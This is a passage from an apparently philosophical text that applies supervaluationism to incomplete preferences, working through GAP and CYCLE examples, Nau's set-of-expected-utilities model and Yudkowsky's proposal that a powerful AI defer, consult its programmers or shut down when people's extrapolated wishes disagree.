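According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. One can apply the same idea to incomplete preferences by treating a claim about an agent's goal as settled if it holds in every completion and open if it holds in only some.

For pairs of options, this returns exactly the preferences that a partial order already contains, because the order's completions share no other comparisons. But it also settles some claims about more than two options. In GAP, it settles that either *a* or *d* is the best post, but not which. In CYCLE, it settles no comparison between two options. It settles only that the options follow the same circular order in every completion, so *b* comes immediately after *a* unless *a* is last.

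This approach needs no assumptions about how likely each completion is. As long as the job-seeker keeps her original preferences, her favourite will be *a* or *d*, whatever selects the completion. If she might lose one of those preferences, this is no longer certain. So where consolidation only fills gaps, the four-premise argument overstates its conclusion, because the starting preferences predict part of the final goal.

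The same approach works when an agent's beliefs are incomplete as well as its values. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents such an agent by a set of expected utilities, which can differ both in the probabilities of events and in the values of outcomes. A comparison between two actions is settled only if every member of the set ranks them the same way. Two candidate goals that rank all outcomes identically can therefore rank actions differently if they are paired with different beliefs about the actions' effects.

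Yudkowsky proposes something similar for a powerful AI, but the amount of agreement required depends on the kind of action. The AI would need less agreement to prevent a narrow range of bad outcomes than to steer humanity towards one particular future. Where people's extrapolated wishes have a large spread, it should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the AI should consult its programmers or shut down.

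An agent that acted only on settled comparisons would not need to consolidate its preferences. With GAP, it would reject *b*, *c* and *e* whenever all five posts were available. It could then take either *a* or *d*, and its preferences would give it no reason to favour one over the other.
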